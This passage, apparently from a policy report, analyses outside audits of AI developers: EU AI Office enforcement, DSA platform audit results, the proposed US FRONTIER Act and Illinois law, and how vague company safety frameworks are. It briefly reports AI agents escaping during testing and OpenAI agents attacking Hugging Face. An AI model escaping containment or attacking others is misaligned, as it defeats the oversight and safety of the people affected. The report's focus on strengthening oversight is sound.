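Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that legal experts disagree about how far the Act covers these incidents. The Act might not fully apply because the agents escaped during testing, while many of its duties concern models on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a weaker objection because they signed the Code, which covers serious incidents throughout a model's life.

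As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have announced a fine, a corrective order or an evaluation of its own under these powers. In November it was still analysing the replies to its first requests. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with questions. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

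The AI Office has meanwhile worked on the rules for evaluators. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It published a report on the discussion in October and said its views there could change. A public score could make it harder for developers to hire a friendly but unqualified evaluator or to claim that they could not find a good one.

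The European Commission is also considering outside scrutiny that would come much closer to an audit of risk governance. *Call for participants* (2026) invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Participants will discuss whether evaluators should see incident records and logs of internal use, what they may publish, and whether individual evaluators should rotate between companies. Someone with that access could find out that Larkfield had skipped a test before the model reached customers. The workshop will not oblige any developer to let evaluators in, but the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so the AI Office could eventually expect developers to use a method that experts come to accept.

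## What have the EU's audits of large online platforms shown?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes large online platforms and search engines pay for yearly outside audits of how they manage risk. The requirement covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. Two rounds of audit reports are public, and companies were still publishing the third in early December 2026.

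These audits are the closest precedent for the one Illinois will require. In both cases, a company hires its own auditor to check whether it meets new duties that have few accepted standards.

### The rules for auditors and companies

Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires an audit at least once a year. It covers all of the company's due diligence duties, from explaining why it removed a post to assessing systemic risks. (In the DSA, these are harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to fundamental rights, civic debate or public health.) The auditor needs proven expertise in risk management, and:

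- must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to in the 12 months after it
- may not audit the same company for more than 10 years in a row
- may not accept a fee that depends on the result

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) interprets related services broadly, to include advice on internal controls and even a one-off test of a content moderation system. But a firm that audits the company's accounts can still be hired for the audit. The company itself has to check that its auditor qualifies.

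Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. They get access to the company's data, staff, premises and test environments, and the company may not influence their methods. Each audit period must start where the previous one ended. The auditor must state a materiality threshold, meaning how large a deviation must be to affect the conclusion. The Illinois Act has no equivalent of these last two rules.

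The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the company has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It may leave confidential information out of the public version.

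For systemic risk, the regulation requires an adequacy review, in which auditors judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". But it also requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is poor but finds that the company meets it still gives a positive conclusion, with a comment.

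### Who did the audits

Three of the Big Four accounting firms carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the auditors of the main social media platforms.

| Auditor | Services it audited in the first round include |
| --- | --- |
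| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat, Google Search |
| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com |
| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

Many of the large audit firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. In the second round of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

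### How many obligations passed and failed

The most complete counts come from KPMG, which is one of the auditors and so has an interest in the subject. Its *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) covers the first round of audits, and its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round with the second.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
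| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024), written by three KPMG staff, earlier counted 18 negative reports in the first round, most likely because it included the two reports without an overall opinion.

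The overall opinions are nearly useless for comparing companies, because a platform with a single late notification can get the same opinion as a platform that ignores most of its duties. In X's second report, KPMG found no negative conclusion on any single obligation, yet the auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations, even though the regulation requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative opinion.

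The auditors' conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, but the fall in failures from 11% to 6% may overstate the improvement. The percentages appear to exclude obligations on which auditors declined to conclude. X also replaced a critical auditor with one that withheld judgement on the duties under investigation, which would reduce failures even if X had changed nothing. The second round also added four platforms, so the two percentages don't cover the same group.

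Audit results improved for some duties and worsened for others. The share of platforms that failed in processing reports of illegal content fell from 36% to 14%. But the share that failed to notify people properly of their decisions on those reports rose from 15% to 43%, the highest failure rate for any duty in the second round. The table compares that duty with broader ones.

| Duty, second round | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
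| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify people of decisions on their reports | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors can check whether a platform sent a notification on time and explained how to appeal, but they have no similar test for whether it has done enough to protect civic debate. Their many comments on the risk duties suggest that they saw weaknesses but hesitated to call them breaches. The audits therefore do not show that platforms manage systemic risk better than they send notifications.

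Some documents from the third round were still missing when Scott and Jahangir (2026) described it on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, so there is no full count to compare with the earlier rounds. They report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy.

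### What researchers criticise, and how auditors reply

Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors' work on systemic risk was mostly limited to procedure. They checked that the company had a documented risk assessment process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do such an assessment, but did not say whether the company should already have done one for a particular feature. To judge that, they would have had to decide what counts as a critical impact.

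Albert concludes that platforms largely define the standards by which auditors judge them. KPMG's first analysis partly supports this conclusion, since it found that many platforms had set benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit. Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* also notes that platforms interpreted the same terms differently.

Auditors' methods also varied. Chapman (2025) argues in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that without clear standards, an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm does it. In the first round, auditors could not test some duties because the Commission had not yet set up what those duties depended on. Zalando's auditor declined to give a conclusion on such duties, while other auditors left them out or gave a positive conclusion. Most audits did not examine whether the company had followed the rules on audits in Article 37; only four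 platforms had their auditors check this. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) also found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data.

The auditors' best reply is that they were working with new duties and little guidance. KPMG points out that platforms had little time to prepare for the first audits and had immature internal controls. For most obligations, auditors therefore checked at least some outcomes directly instead of relying only on the companies' controls. KPMG also sees the many comments on systemic risk as a sign that auditors need more guidance.

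In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their own practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. The guidelines give auditors a benchmark that the audited companies did not write. Auditors have nothing as specific for most other systemic risks.

Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report by December 2025, as both KPMG and Gjorgjiev (2026) note, but their reports were probably not overdue. A newly designated platform's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it. The auditor then has a year to finish, and the platform has three more months to publish the report. Temu's deadline was therefore probably the end of December 2025, and XNXX's was in February 2026. The slow timetable in the rules is a larger problem than late publication, because the public might not learn of a breach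 on the first day of an audit period until 15 months later.

### When auditors declined to conclude

Auditors gave no conclusion on several obligations for nine of the 19 platforms in the first round. Many of these gaps result from guidance by the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors, in many cases, not to reach a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on their systemic risk duties for this reason.

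The coalition argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. This is a reasonable concern, but it would apply to any audit, because an auditor never has all the evidence that might exist, and reasonable assurance does not require it. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites another researcher, Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the practice has a sound legal basis, and says the Commission had not formally addressed it as of December 2025.

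FTI took a different approach with X, reaching conclusions on the duties under investigation even though the Commission had opened proceedings against the company in December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have assessed data-related risks separately but did not produce the assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a safeguard, because leaving the posts up might itself create risk.

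X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the open investigation and legal uncertainty. It then hired BDO, which followed the coalition's guidance and withheld its conclusions on those duties. The DSA allowed both the refusal and the switch, because a company can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and can change auditors at any time. X may have had other reasons to switch, but other companies could easily learn from its example that they can replace a critical auditor.

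### Do the audits agree with the Commission's findings?

There are few cases in which an auditor's conclusion can be compared with the Commission's. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA, which had led to 15 investigations. Only three of those had ended, one with a fine and two with binding promises from the company. Auditors also tend to withhold judgement on duties that the Commission is investigating.

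On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. X's second audit report, published by BDO at about the same time, contained no negative conclusion on any duty. BDO had probably declined to judge the duties at issue rather than cleared X of breaking them, but its report would not have alerted a reader to the breach. The Commission had not yet ruled on the systemic risk duties that FTI said X had broken, so it is unclear whether FTI was right.

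Albert cites the TikTok Lite Rewards programme as an example of what can happen when a platform skips the risk assessment required before launching a feature. The Commission secured a binding commitment from TikTok to withdraw the programme, while TikTok's first auditor reached no conclusion on systemic risk.

Pornhub is a rare case where an auditor and EU officials publicly agree, since the officials have also called on the site to introduce age checks. Their call is not a formal finding that Pornhub broke the law.

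A positive audit conclusion can also be correct without addressing the main worry about a platform. No platform failed the second-round audits on its specific duties for recommendation algorithms, which are to explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version that does not profile users. In July 2026, the EU's Board for Digital Services warned that such algorithms can foster "addiction-like behaviour", according to The Brussels Times' *EU report warns online platform design is driving harms for children*. A platform could meet both duties and still foster such behaviour.

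None of this proves the audits have failed. In *The EU’s Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, Scott (2026) finds it hard to point to meaningful improvements for Europeans since early 2024, but argues that the DSA's success should be judged over years. A review of the law is due in 2027.

### What would carry over to frontier AI developers

Much of the DSA's audit procedure would work for AI developers. The table compares its main features with the Illinois Act.

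| DSA feature | Illinois Act | Would it suit AI developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No related services for a year before and after | Bans financial interests only | Yes, but it would exclude some of the few experts |
| Ten-year limit on one auditor | No limit | Yes, but it would have no effect for a decade |
| No fees that depend on the result | Same rule | Already adopted |
| Access to staff, premises and test systems | "Materials" | Yes, with tighter security |
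| No gaps between audit periods | Period not specified | Yes |
| A conclusion on each duty | Overall compliance, plus material deviations | Yes |
| One failure makes the overall opinion negative | "Substantially complied" | No, it hides large differences |
| Written reply within a month | None | Yes |
| Publication within three months | 30 days after the developer receives the report | No, the Illinois deadline is better |
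| Criteria based on the company's benchmarks | The developer's own framework | It is already the approach, with the same weakness |

The ban on related services would be harder to apply in AI than it looks. Larkfield, the invented developer, hired specialists to attack its filter before release. Under a DSA-style rule, their firm would probably have to wait a year before it could audit Larkfield. The wait makes sense because the firm would otherwise be judging its own tests. But there are only a handful of large AI developers, so a small safety firm might have to choose between testing and auditing each one, whereas an accounting firm can often find another client.

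Platform audits are also easier because a platform handles so many reports of illegal content that an auditor can estimate its error rate from a sample. Some duties of AI developers are similarly easy to check, such as whether Larkfield ran both safeguard tests before a release. But there is no sample of past catastrophes from which to estimate whether its safeguards are good enough. If auditors of platforms check only paperwork when a duty is vague, auditors of AI developers will probably do the same. Audits under the DSA suggest that a law cannot prevent this just by requiring auditors to judge whether safeguards are effective. Someone other than the developer also has to define "effective", as the Commission began to do for the protection of minors.

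DSA auditors may be gaining some relevant experience. Under the Commission's regulation, which already covers chatbots built into platforms, auditors must start with the company's controls and choose their tests according to how robust those controls are. Scott and Jahangir report that companies now consider generative AI across all the harms they assess, and that Google has added risks such as unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But assessing these harms does not teach an auditor how to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

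An annual cycle also suits AI developers less well than platforms. A platform's system for handling complaints may change little in a year, so a report on last year's system is still useful. But a developer could release a model, replace it and withdraw it before the audit report comes out. A yearly audit could still examine how the company makes release decisions, but some checks would need to happen closer to each release.

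Withholding conclusions would do the most damage if the practice spread to AI audits. California is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that case could still be in court when the first Illinois audits begin in 2028. An auditor that followed the European Contact Group's approach might then decline to judge how OpenAI contains its agents during tests, which is probably what most readers would want to know. The Illinois Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied, but does not specify what happens if the auditor says it cannot tell. Legislators could prevent this by stating that an open investigation or lawsuit is not, by itself, a reason to withhold a conclusion.

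## What would a federal audit requirement change in the United States?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, much as Illinois will. The very largest would also have to pay a licensed organisation to judge, at least twice a year, whether their safeguards are good enough. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audits. It has not passed, and one of its two main authors is already rewriting it.

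Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, less than three weeks after the governor of Illinois signed that state's law.

### Which developers the bill covers

The bill uses the same threshold for a frontier model as the state laws, 10^26 operations, but it classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The lower revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year in Illinois.

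A laboratory with billions from investors and modest sales would therefore need an audit under the bill, though not in Illinois. But a company with annual revenue of $600 million that trained a frontier model and spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as large in Illinois and not under the federal bill. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, sees the focus on spending as a way to spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The government could later raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so more frontier developers could fall below the spending threshold if training keeps getting cheaper.

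The bill's definition of affiliates also needs redrafting. Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards the totals, but the bill defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a direct parent.

### The yearly compliance audit

Every large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework and hire a third party each year to check whether it follows that framework. Much of the clause matches the Illinois text almost word for word, including the rules on competence, financial interests, fees and security protocols.

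The federal audit is narrower in one respect, because it covers only the framework. An Illinois auditor must also examine transparency reports and public statements about risk. However, the federal auditor would have a right to see records, personnel and systems, whereas the Illinois Act mentions only "materials". A developer that redacted its published report would also have to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would oversee most of the regime. (A separate clause entitles the same official only to a redacted report on request, so the two provisions need reconciling.)

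The bigger change would be to what the auditor checks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. Illinois law allows Larkfield, the invented developer, to require two safeguard tests before a release without setting a pass mark. Federal regulations could require a pass mark, and the yearly audit would then check Larkfield against a stricter rule. The regulations could also repeat the bill's list of topics and change very little.

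### What counts as acceptable risk

As a second check, each very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, meaning that they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The assessment would include models that the company uses only internally.

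The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose Larkfield has become a very large developer and its next model should bring benefits worth $20 billion. The worst plausible accident would kill 10,000 people, a loss of $100 billion if the IVO values each life at $10 million. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million, and the model passes easily. But on this simple reading it would also pass at a probability of 1 in 6, because the expected loss of about $17 billion is still below the benefits. Few people would accept that chance of 10,000 deaths in return for a useful product.

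An IVO would not have to calculate it that way. The definition requires it to consider probability and magnitude, which leaves room to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But the bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to value a death, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating the probability. Two competent IVOs could agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions because one put the probability at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 4.

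The bill leaves the choice of method largely to the IVOs. A licence applicant must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, favours this approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. The yearly compliance auditor does not need a licence.

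### After an assessment

An IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks warrant it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

| Deadline | Step |
| --- | --- |
| Day 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| Day 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it will respond to any recommendations |
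| 7 days after that reply | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| Day 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a follow-up report with that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

The Under Secretary receives the unredacted audit report, which is an improvement on Illinois, where the report goes only to the developer and officials wait for a redacted copy. If new evidence undermines an earlier favourable finding, the independent verification organization has seven days to file a supplemental report. Officials who suspect that a developer has redacted too much can ask the Under Secretary to compare the public version with the original.

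Yet failing an assessment would not, by itself, break the law. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to a developer that has no IVO, withholds access, misses a report or misleads the government. Larkfield could fail its assessment, reply that it disagreed and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary's regulations might close this gap, because they must address when corrective action is mandatory.

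An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". "Present" could cover almost any dangerous model already in use, though developers would probably argue that the definition means an emergency.

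Ordinary violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. If Larkfield skipped a required test and left the model on the market for 200 days, it might owe up to $200 million. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million. A court could instead decide that the breach happened once, on the day of the release. Government lawyers could also seek an injunction, which the Illinois Act does not provide for.

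### What came from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader proposal on 4 June. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, also covered jobs, fraud and cybersecurity. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office shows that the draft already contained the IVOs and the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The table compares the two texts, taking its account of the draft from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

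| | June draft | July bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Very large frontier developers only |
| How often | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Separate yearly audit | Not described | All large frontier developers |
| Overseer | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
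| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Expiry | Audit rules and the main limits on states end after three years | None |

The July bill permanently takes power from the states, though less than the draft would have. It also drops the draft's whistleblower protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises this omission. The protections matter for audits because an employee who knows about a skipped test may be the auditor's best source.

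The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observed that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over releases (IAPP). The July bill still does not require approval before release, although the Secretary's emergency power comes close to a veto in extreme cases.

### What Section 9 would do to the Illinois audit

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Section 9(b) provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Illinois audit requirement clearly falls under third-party auditing, and none of the exceptions covers it. Those exceptions protect general laws, rules for companies that use AI, child-safety laws and rules for a state's own purchases.

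Illinois would have to rely on the word "new", which the bill does not define. The state could argue that a duty it enacted in July 2026 is not new because it predates the federal law. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. Illinois might then still enforce a requirement to audit the framework, but not its wider audit of public statements or any audit of a company below the federal spending threshold.

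The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests the opposite, describing the clause as aimed at existing statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A summary is not part of the law, and some judges would give it little weight. Still, the most likely outcome is that Illinois could no longer enforce its audit requirement. California's rules for auditors might have a better chance of surviving, to the extent that they place duties on auditors and not on developers.

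The timing creates a further problem, because preemption would start as soon as the bill became law but the federal duties would not. Suppose the president signed it on 1 September 2027:

- The Illinois audit duty, due to begin in January 2028, would never take effect.
- Large developers would have until 1 September 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor.
- California could stop being able to enforce its framework requirement a year before the federal one began.
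- Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO. The licensing rules would be due by the end of February 2028, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing a licence.

In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far and says state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could ensure this by adding a start date to Section 9.

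States would keep some power. A state attorney general who opted in could receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law, which carries much larger penalties. Suits under general laws, such as California's nuisance claim against OpenAI, would probably also still be allowed.

### Trahan's rewrite and the bill's prospects

In November, Trahan moved to abandon much of this bargain. Her new version would preempt only less strict state laws and broaden the duty to report incidents, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Developers would also face new disclosure rules and audits for recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to develop the next models while people do little of the work.

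The Illinois audit would be much more likely to survive under that rule, but the outcome would depend on how the bill compares stringency. The Illinois audit covers more of a developer's duties and applies to some companies that spend less. The July bill has higher penalties, better access for auditors and an adequacy review. A court that compared the laws as a whole might find the Illinois law less stringent. Comparing them duty by duty would preserve at least part of the Illinois audit.

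Developers might then face both federal and state audits. The Illinois Act allows a company to comply through a federal standard with equivalent audits, so state officials could avoid much of the duplication by designating the federal law as such a standard. One auditor could also gather the evidence for both reports.

The audits of recursive self-improvement would fill a less obvious gap, since the July bill already covers catastrophic risks from internal use. An auditor who checks only Larkfield's framework might never ask how much of its next model another AI designed, or whether an engineer reviewed the changes. A specific duty would make those questions part of the audit. It would also need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement, because a developer may use AI for anything from fixing a typing error to planning a training run.

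Trahan released an updated section-by-section summary on 19 November and promised the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. As of early December 2026, that text does not appear to be public. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The full July text is available, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

That bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate. This helps Trahan's version, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto hers. She will probably still need Republican support, so Obernolte's objections matter even if she proceeds without him.

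### Who supports a federal audit, and on what terms

OpenAI supports the independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argues that national rules should be mandatory because advanced AI carries serious risks that will spread beyond a few laboratories. OpenAI had backed state legislation before, but this was the first time it had supported a federal audit mandate. Its position leaves open whether it would accept a federal audit requirement that left the Illinois one in place.

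Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. The sponsors' main argument for national rules is that they would avoid a patchwork of state requirements. That argument is fairly weak for audits now, because only Illinois requires one, but it would get stronger if other states adopted different audit requirements.

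Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO objected to the draft's preemption. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed passing the draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill is somewhat closer than the draft to the bill LawAI described.

State officials have resisted federal preemption more generally. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over a December 2025 executive order, and that attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia joined the wider opposition. The order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. It shows that the White House also wants to limit state AI laws, but for outside audits the White House has so far chosen a voluntary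 agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four steps include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to reports by NDTV Profit and the Associated Press. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

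The accord and the bill both call for an outside check on a company's own controls. The accord needs no vote in Congress, so signatories could hire auditors immediately and help build a profession that barely exists. But a developer can decline to sign, and the accord sets no penalty for a signatory that dismisses its auditor. The bill would apply to any company above its thresholds, give auditors a legal right of access and require their findings to be published.

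A voluntary accord also cannot preempt state law, so signatories that qualify as large frontier developers must still prepare for the Illinois audit in January 2028. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls, a state could sue under ordinary consumer-protection law, regardless of the accord's legal status.

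## Should auditors test compliance or the adequacy of safeguards?

An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework can give a careless company that promised little a better report than a careful company that broke one of its precise promises. Auditors can avoid this problem by judging whether the safeguards are adequate, but someone then has to decide how safe a model must be, and experts disagree about that.

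### Two frameworks and two opinions

Suppose two developers, Ashdown and Brackwell, each release eight models in a year. All the models could help someone make a pathogen, so both companies filter dangerous questions. Their frameworks both cover every topic on the Illinois list.

Ashdown's framework forbids any release until outside testers have made 1,000 attempts to get past the filter and fewer than 10 have succeeded. Ashdown follows this rule for seven releases. The eighth time, a manager puts the model on sale nine days before the testers finish. The testers then report 4 successes, so the model would have passed.

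Brackwell's framework commits it to "consider safeguard testing where appropriate" and to release a model once its executives judge the risk acceptable. The executives consider testing all eight models and decide to test two. In each test, about 90 of 1,000 attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed. The executives judge the risk acceptable and release all eight models.

| | Ashdown | Brackwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
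| Models tested | 8 of 8, one of them late | 2 of 8 |
| Attacks that beat the filter | Under 1% | About 9% |
| Likely opinion in Illinois | Substantially complied, with one material deviation | Substantially complied |
| Opinion if one failure decides the result, as for EU platforms | Negative | Positive |
| Maximum Illinois penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million | None |
| Likely adequacy review | Good safeguards, one serious lapse in control | Inadequate safeguards |

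Neither compliance auditor has made a mistake. Brackwell's auditor could recommend a clearer rule, but Brackwell could ignore the advice.

Ashdown's lawyers might suggest changing "no release until" to "we aim to test before release", which Illinois would allow. Tougher penalties for breaches would make that edit more attractive, so they could weaken frameworks. Ashdown has a reason to keep its rule, because customers can read both frameworks and might prefer the stricter one. But they would have to compare the frameworks themselves, since the audit opinions would make Brackwell look better.

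### How vague real frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for the twelve companies that had published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, working at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

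For each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, two more reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

The median overall score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, using only commitments that at least one company has already made. However, no company scored above 10% for setting a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail. Ashdown's limit of 10 successes in 1,000 attempts would be stricter than anything in the twelve real frameworks.

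Much of the wording resembles Brackwell's. Most companies set thresholds in terms like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help counts as meaningful. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An auditor could rarely find that xAI had broken that commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them, so a compliance auditor may be unable to reach a finding even when the developer is trying to cooperate.

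The study also scored commitments to internal and external audits. The table shows the eight companies whose external-audit provisions the researchers discuss individually.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Internal audit | External audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% |
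| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 25% |

Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored 50% because it says its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it is unclear whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only procedure.

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, scored highest on external audit because it promises a yearly outside audit of its compliance with its framework and says it will seek expert advice on its safeguards. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write that framework, which is a reason to treat the score with some caution. OpenAI's commitments are closer to an adequacy review. It requires independent audits of its security at one capability level. It also provides for outsiders to test its safeguards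 by attacking them, but only if it considers this necessary and good testers are available. It does not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework.

These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company with excellent private practices and a short framework would score badly, and a company that promised an audit could still hire a poor auditor. The study also can't show that audits make companies weaken their promises, because no law required these audits. It does give one example of a company loosening its framework. xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

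### What Anthropic's reviewers check

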